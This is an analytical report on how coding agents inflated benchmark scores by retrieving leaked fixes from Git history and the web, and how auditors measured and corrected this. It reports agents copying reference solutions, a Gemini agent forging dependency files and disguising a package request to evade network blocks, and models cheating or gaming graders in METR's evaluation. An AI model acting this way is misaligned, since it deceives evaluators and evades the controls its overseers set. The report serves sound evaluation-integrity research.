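### Clustering unusual behaviour

All of these methods work best when the auditor knows what to look for. Hodoscope, the tool that exposed the Commit0 leak, is meant for use before anyone knows there is a leak. It takes transcripts from at least two groups, such as two models on the same benchmark, and maps what the agents did for a person to explore, without giving a verdict.

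The tool first splits each transcript into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, leaving out file names and project names, so reading part of a Django file and reading part of a SymPy file should get nearly the same summary. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and a standard algorithm plots each list as a point on a flat map.

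Hodoscope then looks for places where one group's actions are unusually dense. If there are $K$ groups and $f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$, it calculates

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p),$$

which is the group's own density minus the average density of the others. Areas with a high value appear in red, and the reviewer clicks on points there to read the original commands.

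Zhong and colleagues compared M2.5 with 14 other models on Commit0 and saw a cluster of Git commands. They read a few examples and found the agent locating the commits that held the original code and copying it. They told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the Git history and reran the models.

The rerun provides strong evidence about M2.5 but weaker evidence about the other four models whose scores fell. All the published scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a set of 16 tasks. If so, M2.5 solved five fewer tasks in the rerun, and the other four each solved two fewer. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, fell from 62.5% to 50.0%. One model could drop two tasks by chance, but it would be odd for all four to do so.

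Hodoscope also suggests an order for reviewing the actions, which can save a lot of reading. In tests on three benchmarks, the first clear case of misbehaviour appeared, on average, within the first four actions. In random order, it took an average of 6 actions on Commit0, 29 on SWE-bench and 91 on a set of impossible tasks. The gain on Commit0 was small because about 17% of M2.5's actions there were Git-history commands, so reviewing in random order would soon turn one up. Analysing 11,855 actions for the SWE-bench test cost about $35.

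A red cluster can be a false alarm, because models also differ in harmless habits, such as how they debug. Zhong and colleagues accept this and leave the reviewer to decide whether it is one. A more worrying problem is that the map can miss leaks. If every model uses the same shortcut equally often, the densities cancel out, and if only one run uses it, it may not form a visible cluster.

### What counts as retrieval

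Even with perfect transcripts and unlimited time, two auditors could report very different rates, because they disagree about what to count.

Auditors disagree about whether browsing the commit history counts as cheating. Gui treats a routine `git log --all` as honest work even if it shows future commits. Ludwig and colleagues tell their judges to count the same command as an attempt to cheat, even if the agent says it only wants a reference. They do allow agents to look at the base commit and anything before it.

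A definition of leakage that covers only future commits would miss Commit0, where an agent could copy the entire answer from commits made before its starting point. A rule based on whether the material contains the answer would have covered both Commit0 and SWE-bench, but a judge would need the reference solution to apply it.

Some auditors count every attempt to retrieve an answer, and others count only those in which the agent retrieved something. For a model it had trained without monitoring, the Qwen Team reports that 51.49% of runs on SWE-bench Verified matched a suspicious pattern and 41.35% both matched and passed. In the runs that did both, the agent still may not have needed what it found, or even used it.

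Audits also differ on whether to count recall from training. Gui excludes it. Ludwig and colleagues count it if the agent acts on it, for instance by writing the remembered code into a file, but not if the agent merely wonders what the real fix looked like.

These choices can matter more than the behaviour of the model. Ludwig and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, on SWE-bench Multilingual with ordinary instructions, no network and no future commits in the container. Their figures give at least four different rates for the same set of runs:

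| What the auditor counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Any attempt, including recall that the agent acted on | 91.0% |
| Shortcuts that helped the agent | 34.0% |
| Shortcuts that helped, in runs that passed | 26.3% |
| Shortcuts that helped, leaving out recall | About 0.1% |

An auditor could accurately report that this agent cheated in 91.0% of runs or in 0.1%, depending on whether cheating means looking for an answer or obtaining one. The higher figure is a fair measure of how readily the model looks for an answer, but the lower one is more relevant to whether the container leaked, and it indicates that almost nothing did.

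The definition may also explain part of the gap between two counts for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat reported more than 12% from Datacurve's audit. *Dissecting model behavior* reported 4.67%, but it counted only agents that opened the exact commit and then passed.

Audits can disagree even when their definitions cover the same behavior. Cursor's auditor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix on the web in 57% of its SWE-Bench Pro runs. Gui ran the same model three times on each of 20 tasks and found nothing suspicious apart from the package queries on the FFmpeg build task. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported in earlier ones. Cursor's result makes that hard to accept, because Gui's definition also counts trying to fetch a fix over the network. The difference in set-up is a more likely explanation than an improvement in the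 model, since Gui's agents worked in a read-only planning mode with no network, and Jain found that the prompt affects how often agents search.

### Whether looking up a fix is legitimate

These definitions reflect a disagreement about whether looking up a fix is wrong at all. A sensible engineer who finds a bug in an open-source library will check whether somebody has already fixed it, because an existing fix has usually been reviewed and tested, and writing another would waste time. An agent that refused to look would be less useful, so it seems perverse for a benchmark to penalise looking.

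Evaluators accept part of this argument. For a benchmark about exploiting known software vulnerabilities, CAISI first told agents not to look up any additional information. It later decided that this was too strict, because human researchers often download the vulnerable program's source code to study it. The new rule allows such downloads but still forbids looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Jain also thinks that evaluations should leave the network and the history accessible if they are meant to test how well agents use everything around a real project.

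CAISI replies that SWE-bench is supposed to imitate fixing a bug that is still open. An engineer working on such a bug may find documentation or a similar bug by searching, but can't find the fix, because nobody has written it. An agent that passes by finding the fix has used a method that won't work on the real task.

CAISI's reply seems right about the score, at least when people use it to judge how much new work an agent can do. Every bug in SWE-bench has a published fix, so a score from an open run predicts only how an agent would do when somebody else has already solved the problem. Many real bugs have also been fixed somewhere already, especially for people who maintain old releases, and a benchmark of such jobs would be worth having.

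A retrieved answer doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved. If the evaluator left the network on and gave no rule against searching, the agent did what many employers would want. CAISI advises evaluators to write clear rules into the task without forbidding legitimate methods, and then to enforce them. When it rewrote its own prompts this way, its judges also raised fewer false alarms.

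## How far leaks raised scores

A count of retrieved answers can overstate how many points a leak added, because agents also look up fixes they could have written themselves. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the leak open, and copies the fix in 40 of those 80. With the leak closed, it solves 30 of those 40 itself and fails the other 10, while its other results stay the same. Its score drops to 70%, so the leak added 10 points, although the agent copied half of its passing fixes.

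Let $r$ be the share of all tasks that the agent passed by retrieval, and $u$ the fraction of those that it would have failed without the answer. If sealing the run doesn't change the agent's other results, then

$$\text{inflation} = r \times u.$$

In the example, $0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10$. Auditing the transcripts gives an estimate of $r$, and rerunning the benchmark with the leaks closed gives the inflation. An evaluator needs both to work out $u$.

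Guessing $u$ from the model's general ability is risky because the retrieved tasks may be unusually hard. Gui found that attempts to recover an answer were rare on easy problems and usually began after an honest attempt had stalled. An agent that looks up answers only when it is stuck will have a $u$ close to 1.

Evaluators who strike out every retrieved pass without a rerun implicitly assume that $u$ is 1. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* describes a stricter rule for agents whose Git access can't be fully disabled. A passing run counts as a failure if its transcript contains `git log` or `git show`, even if the agent only read old commits and then fixed the bug itself.

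### Cursor's open and sealed runs

In Cursor's study, published in June 2026, an auditing agent read 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting (effort controls how much a model reasons and works before it stops). Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of the transcripts and took it from the Git history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

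Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single commit, blocked network access except to package registries, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study.

For Opus 4.8, the percentages convert to tasks as follows:

- The open score of 87.1% is about 637 passes out of 731.
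- Of those 637 passes, 63% is about 401 retrieved fixes.
- The sealed score of 73.0% is about 534 passes, a net loss of 103.

$$u \approx \frac{103}{401} \approx 0.26$$

So Opus 4.8 needed about a quarter of the fixes it retrieved, and could probably have passed the other 300 or so tasks without them. If Cursor had counted all 401 tasks as failures instead of rerunning them, the score would have been 32%, less than half the sealed-run score.

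A quarter is also close to the share of all tasks that Opus 4.8 failed when sealed, 27%, as one would expect if it looked up fixes more or less regardless of difficulty. Gui's agents behaved differently, but their tasks were chosen to be hard, and a model that retrieves the fix in most of its runs is unlikely to be doing so only when it struggles.

Other groups found similar fractions. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied solutions to 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked, so it needed copying for about a third. When Ludwig and colleagues closed the network for the three open models they tested on SWE-bench Multilingual, the net loss was 18% to 26% of the passes that had used a shortcut.

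Jain doesn't report how many of Composer 2.5's passes relied on a retrieved fix, so $u$ is unknown for this model. But if retrieval explains the whole 20.7-point drop, Composer must have retrieved the fix in at least 28% of its open-run passes.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the results, because Composer competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and Jain recommends Cursor's private benchmark, CursorBench, as less exposed to these leaks. However, the study makes Composer look worse than its rivals, and Jain writes that Cursor no longer treats Composer's open SWE-Bench Pro score as reliable. That makes a bias in Cursor's favour less likely, though it would be better evidence if an outside group repeated the sealed runs.

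### Results by model and effort setting

Cursor also ran 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. The scores below are percentages, and the last two columns give each combination's rank before and after sealing.

| Model and effort | Open | Sealed | Fall in points | Open rank | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8, extra high | 88.86 | 80.67 | 8.2 | 2 | 2 |
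| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7, extra high | 83.74 | 78.60 | 5.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 83.09 | 79.26 | 3.8 | 5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8, medium | 81.87 | 77.84 | 4.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7, high | 81.42 | 77.75 | 3.7 | 7 | 7 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.51 | 74.36 | 5.2 | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 | 10 | 11 |
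| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 | 11 | 13 |
| Opus 4.7, medium | 77.33 | 75.72 | 1.6 | 12 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 77.30 | 74.70 | 2.6 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 76.80 | 73.30 | 3.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 | 15 | 8 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 76.11 | 75.22 | 0.9 | 16 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7, low | 75.89 | 72.64 | 3.3 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.30 | 74.20 | 1.1 | 18 | 15 |

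Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common in newer, more sophisticated models. The Claude results fit this well, since scores at maximum effort fell by 0.3 points for Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. But GPT-5.5 lost slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same settings, and Jain acknowledges that the GPT models show no such increase and generally have smaller gaps. The trend may therefore be limited to one developer's models (and perhaps Composer) and not extend to capable models in general.

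The leaks also exaggerated the benefit of extra effort. Going from low to maximum effort raised Opus 4.8's open score by 11.7 points but its sealed score by 7.7, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. An agent that works longer also has more time to search for somebody else's solution.

### Removing only the later history

Cursor closed several routes at once, so its results can't show how much each one contributed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by researchers at Amazon, isolates the effect of the Git history. The researchers ran 13 models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, five times each, in the public containers and again in containers without the later commits. Both sets of containers had the same working files and no internet access.

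| Model | Open | Sealed | Fall in points | Open rank | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | 3.32 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57 | 57.45 | 1.12 | 2 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.87 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.47 | 55.90 | 0.57 | 4 | 3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | 0.88 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | −0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 53.87 | 53.51 | 0.36 | 7 | 6 |
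| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | 3.66 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.57 | 51.02 | 0.55 | 9 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15 | 50.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.43 | 50.04 | −0.61 | 11 | 10 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 46.37 | 45.82 | 0.55 | 12 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.0 | 44.26 | 44.10 | 0.16 | 13 | 13 |

Each open score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.6 points. If the sealed scores are equally precise, the difference between a model's open and sealed scores has a margin of about 2.3 points. Only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fell by more than that. The other ten changes, including the two Gemini scores that rose, could be due to chance.

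These results can also be used to check the paper's count of retrieved fixes. Opus 4.6 opened the exact fix and then passed on 4.67% of tasks, but it lost 6.87 points, which would make $u$ greater than 1. Chance could explain some of the excess, but it is more likely that the count is only a lower bound. GPT-5.4 opened the exact fix and then passed on 5.33% of tasks and lost 3.32 points, so it needed at most about 62% of the fixes it retrieved.

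The paper's introduction reports inflation of up to 6.9 points, but in a separate table on open models, Qwen3-Coder Next fell 14.4 points, from 57.75% to 43.39%. It had not been told to look at the history. The other three Qwen models lost less than two points or gained slightly.

Scores in the leaky containers rose further with the added instructions to inspect the Git history. Qwen3-Coder Next reached 64.51%, 21 points above its sealed score, and Qwen3.6 27B reached 66.81%, 17 points above its sealed score. Some of the gain could be legitimate, since old commits help explain the code, and the paper reports no sealed run with the same instructions. But the paper attributes 27.6 points of Qwen3-Coder Next's score and 23.1 points of Qwen3.6 27B's to leaked history, so the legitimate gain was probably small.

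### The disagreement over Opus 4.6

When Cursor closed the leaks, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro. The Amazon team found a loss of 6.87 points for the same model on the same tasks. Cursor should have found the larger loss because it closed more routes, while the Amazon team left the earlier history in place and had no web access to remove.

Differences between the containers don't seem to explain this. Jain notes that Cursor's SWE-bench containers predated the official clean-up of the commit history, which would have made Cursor's open runs leak more. The auditor also saw Opus 4.8 take fixes from the history in Cursor's SWE-Bench Pro runs, so at least some of those containers held future commits.

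The effort setting is also unlikely to explain the difference. The Amazon team ran Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, but Cursor found almost no loss in score on SWE-bench Multilingual at either high or maximum effort.

The prompt is a better explanation. Jain warns that the size of the gaps depends on it. Qwen3.6 27B's open score was 1.7 points above its sealed score under ordinary instructions and 17 points above it with the Git instructions. The Amazon harness has a Claude-specific prompt that encourages heavy tool use, with targets such as 50 or more calls. However, the paper's settings list a general prompt for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, so the Claude-specific prompt may not have been used there. Neither group has tried the other's prompt.

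Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. Jain gives no margins of error, and if Cursor ran each condition only once, the difference between two scores on 731 tasks could be off by up to about five points. An error that large would narrow the disagreement but not quite remove it.

Opus 4.6 did read fixes from the history in some set-ups. Datacurve flagged it for this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). The model's SWE-Bench Pro score could therefore be inflated by anywhere from almost nothing to about seven points, depending on the evaluator's set-up.

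### Why one group's sealed score can't correct another's

Differences between harnesses can be as large as the effect of a leak. In a CAIS run that isolated the Git history and blocked GitHub, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. That is higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had published and about six points above the Amazon team's sealed result. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses. The model scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex. For the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, the difference was nearly 15 points.

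For the same reason, subtracting Cursor's 14 points from the score Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 could remove too much. Anthropic's score was 69.2%, according to the newsletter Sloth Bytes, and the Amazon team measured 68.48% in leaky containers without internet access. Both are below Cursor's sealed score of 73.0%. The 14 points measure inflation in Cursor's open set-up, where the agent could search the web, and Anthropic's figure may be inflated by much less.

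The published score for Qwen3-Coder Next, 44.3%, is also close to the Amazon team's sealed result and far below the open one. Its developer may have used clean containers, or a harness in which the model rarely looked at the history.

### Other effects of sealing a run

The inflation formula assumes that sealing the environment affects only the passes that relied on a retrieved fix, which is never quite true. An agent without a network also loses documentation and any page or image linked from the bug report. Cursor's agents lost the project's earlier history too. However, Cursor kept the package registries open, so the sealed scores could still include a few passes that used fixes retrieved from newer releases.

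Few answers to DeepSWE's tasks are published, so it gives a rough idea of how much closing the network lowers scores apart from blocking those answers. In the experiment by Ludwig and colleagues, closing it lowered DeepSWE scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points, and some of that drop came from losing the few answers that agents did find. A drop of this size would account for a noticeable part of Cursor's smaller gaps but leave most of the 14.1- and 20.7-point gaps unexplained.

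Results also change from run to run. Dan and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on their revised benchmark, and differences in task, model and harness left about 65% of the variation in passes and failures unexplained. They also cite a separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. After that repair closed the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. Run-to-run variation presumably explains some of the 186 changes, as it does the 15, so the net loss measures inflation better than the number of lost passes.

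Unfair tests make $u$ harder to interpret, because a correct original fix can fail them even though a copied fix passes. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, often because the tests checked for details missing from the prompt. So an agent that passed a task by copying but fails it when sealed may still be able to fix the bug.

Faulty tasks may have lowered some scores by more than leaked history raised them. After Dan and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the remaining 642 with the leaks closed. The Amazon team had measured 79.53% for a model it lists as Opus 5.0 on the original tasks, with future commits still available. The gap is about 20 points, although the harnesses and task sets differ.

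Sealing the environment can't remove what a model remembers from training, so a sealed rerun can understate how far a leak raised scores. An agent that would have downloaded a fix may remember enough of it to pass anyway. Dan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own sealed results. Anthropic screens for memorised problems and says, in a footnote to its Opus 4.7 announcement, that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 holds without them. But according to ddxgz's *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic published the full score without listing the flagged problems or giving the score with them excluded.

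Forged packages can also make a sealed score too high. Dan and colleagues caught a Gemini model forging dependency files in three tasks. An evaluator who grades in the agent's own container would count such runs as passes and so underestimate how much leaks inflate scores.

### Changes in the rankings

Leaks inflate some models' scores far more than others, so rankings change when the inflation is removed. In Cursor's Multilingual results, Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. Opus 4.6's score hardly changed, but it moved up because the scores of models above it fell. The top three places stayed the same.

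Most of these rank changes reflect small score differences. In the open runs, less than four points separated ninth place from eighteenth, so losing a few tasks could move a model down half the table. Composer's 7.5-point loss is large enough to take seriously, but the exact order of the GPT models means little.

The Amazon results matter more for claims of progress, because the newer models outscored the older ones only in the leaky containers. There, Opus 4.6 scored 2.9 points higher than Opus 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.5. With the later history removed, Opus 4.6 scored 3.1 points lower than Opus 4.5, and the two Sonnets were level.

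In CAIS's sealed set-up, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%. Another group closed the same leak in a different harness and got the opposite order, so its result doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 is the weaker programmer.

Small score differences can decide the top rankings on a mature benchmark, even without leaks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined 254 SWE-bench submissions and found that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so they differed on only 164. With scores this close, five leaked fixes would add one percentage point to an entry's score and could put it first.

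Similar caution applies to comparing developers' published scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, the published scores are 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, but ddxgz argues that the two can't be compared directly. Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead is smaller than the drop in Opus 4.6's score in the Amazon experiment. The lead could still be real, but showing that would require sealed runs of both models in the same harness.

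## How published scores and leaderboards were corrected

Rerunning a benchmark in a sealed environment shows how much a leak inflated a score, but the inflated score stays in launch posts and leaderboards until someone replaces it. Developers, benchmark makers and outside evaluators have all issued corrections. Some removed the effect of a leak, but the largest corrections mostly addressed faulty tests and often raised scores.

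### IQuest-Coder restates its score

IQuest-Coder-V1 is a family of open coding models from IQuestLab, the AI research arm of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant. When IQuestLab released it on 1 January 2026, it reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the 40-billion-parameter version. That would have put a fairly small open model above Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%.

IQuestLab had also published the transcripts behind the score. According to a discussion on Hacker News, people who read them found the agent looking up future commits that contained the fixes. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, replied there that the team had already fixed the fault and told evaluators to use the current code and container images. According to aicybr's article *IQuest-Coder-V1* (4 January 2026), IQuestLab had used outdated images that still contained the later commit history, and it scored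 76.2% when it reran the benchmark in the official environment.

The score fell from 407 passes to 381 on the 500 tasks. If the rerun changed nothing except the images, the leak had added 5.2 percentage points. In the developer's own comparison table, the corrected score is level with Gemini 3 Pro, slightly below GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and still the highest among the open models.

The commenters disagreed about how much to blame the developer. One took the published transcripts as a sign of an honest oversight by people new to benchmarking. Another agreed but thought the researchers must not have read any outputs, because they would have caught the problem immediately. That criticism is a little unfair, since the leak changed the net result on only 26 of 500 tasks and a random transcript might well have looked normal. But reading a few dozen would probably have exposed the fault,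 which had been public since September 2025.

The new score did not replace the old one everywhere. IQuestLab gives 76.2% on its model page, but a software catalogue, SourcePulse's *IQuest-Coder-V1 by IQuestLab*, lists 81.4%. The passage on SWE-bench Verified in the developer's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) gives only the lower score and doesn't explain why the two differ. The results table also lists 76.2% for two variants of the model, along with identical scores on two other benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

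### Checks by the SWE-bench team

Outsiders did the checking in the IQuest-Coder case, but the SWE-bench team has also tried to check entries on its own leaderboard. In November 2025, a team member wrote a script that strips out comments and looks for a word-for-word copy of the reference patch inside each submitted patch (SWE-bench, 2025). An entry is suspicious if a high percentage of its patches match.

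A high percentage of matches over hundreds of tasks is less likely to be due to chance than a single match. Otherwise, the script has the same limits as any comparison with the reference solution, so it can flag entries that deserve a closer look but can't rule out problems in the rest.

The SWE-bench team also runs models itself. According to SWE-bench, the leaderboard marks runs that the team performed or checked directly, and its default view of the 500 Verified tasks shows every model run in the same small harness. The team ran the latest models this way in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because the labs had not reported them themselves. Epoch AI provides a second independent set of scores, from runs in containers without network access. These newer runs give readers better scores to use, but they don't revise the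 older entries, which came from many different harnesses.

### DeepSWE's withdrawn results

A benchmark's testers can leak answers themselves. The only detailed account of such a case on DeepSWE is second-hand and partly unclear. According to Mentat, an auditor posted very low solve rates for one model, then withdrew them because the testers had "applied verifier test patches before running the agent". This let the model read the acceptance tests while it worked.

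Mentat presents this as Datacurve retracting its own scores, but its description of an auditor makes it unclear whether Datacurve or an outsider did the faulty run. The explanation is also odd, since seeing the tests should have raised the model's score. Mentat mentions other problems with the comparison, including routing errors and a cheap model left on default settings while its rivals used tuned ones. These seem more likely to have caused the low scores. Withdrawing the results was right in any case, because the run had not followed the benchmark's conditions.

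According to Datacurve's documentation, since version 1.1 the agent commits its work in one container, and a script extracts those commits as a patch and grades them in a second, untouched container. This should make this mistake less likely, because the tests don't need to be in the agent's container.

Some of DeepSWE's reference solutions have also failed their own tests, a problem unrelated to leaks. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside tester ran all 113 solutions. Every one failed at first because the tester's machine lacked a piece of container software, and four still failed after the tester installed it. If no other solution can pass those four tasks, the highest possible score is 109 out of 113, or 96.5%.

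### METR declines to give GPT-5.6 Sol a score

Correcting a score requires a better number to replace it, and sometimes there isn't one. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks (METR, 2026). METR expresses the result as a time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

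METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

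The first row assumes that Sol would have failed every one of those tasks without cheating ($u = 1$ in the inflation formula), and the last assumes that it would have passed them all ($u = 0$). The middle row leaves the runs out, which avoids both assumptions but discards information. Its interval is so wide because METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate this high.

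METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. It judged the model's abilities from other evidence, mainly benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That is probably the best METR could do, though the other benchmarks may have leaks too.

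The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours reflects grader gaming as well as environment leaks, because METR's definition of cheating covers any exploited bug or forbidden strategy. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

### Why OpenAI gave up two benchmarks

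OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-Bench Pro in July. Both benchmarks had leaked future commits, but OpenAI did not cite the leaks as a reason for either decision.

The February decision rested on faulty tests and training contamination. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. Some tests required unstated details, like the Pylint function name. Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, and the hidden tests checked all three, but the benchmark's description covered only one.

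These faults affect at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI considered these tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or a human expert. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI thought nearly impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not explicitly specified in the description, but the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. A model that passes an unfair test this way has probably seen the project's later code or release notes in training.

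OpenAI used a similar method on SWE-Bench Pro, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each task separately, and they found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures.

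The faults fell into four groups, none of which was a leak. Some tests were too strict, some prompts left out requirements, some prompts were misleading, and some tests checked too little. In one task, the example line in the prompt began with one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the example exactly would fail.

OpenAI's post doesn't explain how a model could pass so many of the tasks that the audit called broken. The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, that model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents called broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Tests that check too little would let incomplete work through, but they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks in the first count and 69 in the second. The model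 must therefore have passed at least 26 broken tasks by the first count, and 36 by the second, that had a different main fault, one that might have been expected to block a correct solution.

An agent could have guessed what some of those tests required, happened to follow the same convention as the project, remembered the real fix, or copied it. The pass rate alone doesn't show which of these happened, but it does show that some "broken" tests can be passed.

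### How Scale AI and Reflection AI revised SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised developers to treat SWE-Bench Pro results with care. Scale AI, which created the benchmark, worked with Reflection AI to repair it, and they published SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026.

After the team blocked GitHub, the model that had copied 351 solutions from the site lost 114 of those passes, or 15.6% of the 731 tasks. The leak may therefore have added up to 15.6 points to its score, though some of those passes might have turned into failures on any second run. The effect is close in size to the 14.1-point drop that Cursor measured for Claude Opus 4.8.

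Dan and colleagues removed the later Git history from every container and restricted the agent's network access to the model itself. The restriction stopped a Gemini agent that had disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model. If the grades from the clean container and the agent's own container differ, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results.

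Repairing the tasks took much more work than closing the leaks. After an early round of automatic checks and revisions, the team audited all 731 tasks in two ways. In one audit, a language model compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed what it flagged. In the other, strong agents attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second audit flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

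Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which complaints were justified. If the fault lay in a task's tests, they discarded the task instead of rewriting the tests to match the instruction. When they corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original task or the reference solution had to write a solution from the new text. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

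In a final review, the team changed many tasks that the audits had not flagged. In all, it repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table groups the 480 repaired or discarded tasks by their main fault and gives the effect each fault would usually have.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader or container decides the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
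| Tests require something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task becomes easier |
| Tests check too little, or the wrong details | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work can pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

### Why scores rose after the leaks were closed

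Scores on V2 are very high, even though closing a leak should lower them. Claude Opus 5 passes all but four tasks (99.4%). Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest of the 11 systems reported, passes 87.2%.

The counts in the table account for most of this. Faults that make correct work fail were the main problem in 403 of the 480 tasks, compared with only 56 for faults that make a task easier. The first number probably overstates the harm, because many of the repairs to graders were precautions, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole suite. Even so, the repairs could raise scores far more than they could lower them.

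One repaired task came from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Any correct solution had to update a sample settings file, which the hidden tests also changed. The old grader tried to apply its version on top of the agent's, but the two conflicted, so the agent failed before the tests ran. Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs this way. The new grader restores the original file first, so the same patch now passes.

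Another task, from the security scanner vuls, concerned macOS applications whose names the program could not read. The hidden test required the name `Sample`, taken from the folder `Sample.app`, but the instruction left out the step of removing `.app`. Agents reported `Sample.app`, and no run passed. Once the instruction included this step, all five systems tried on the task solved it.

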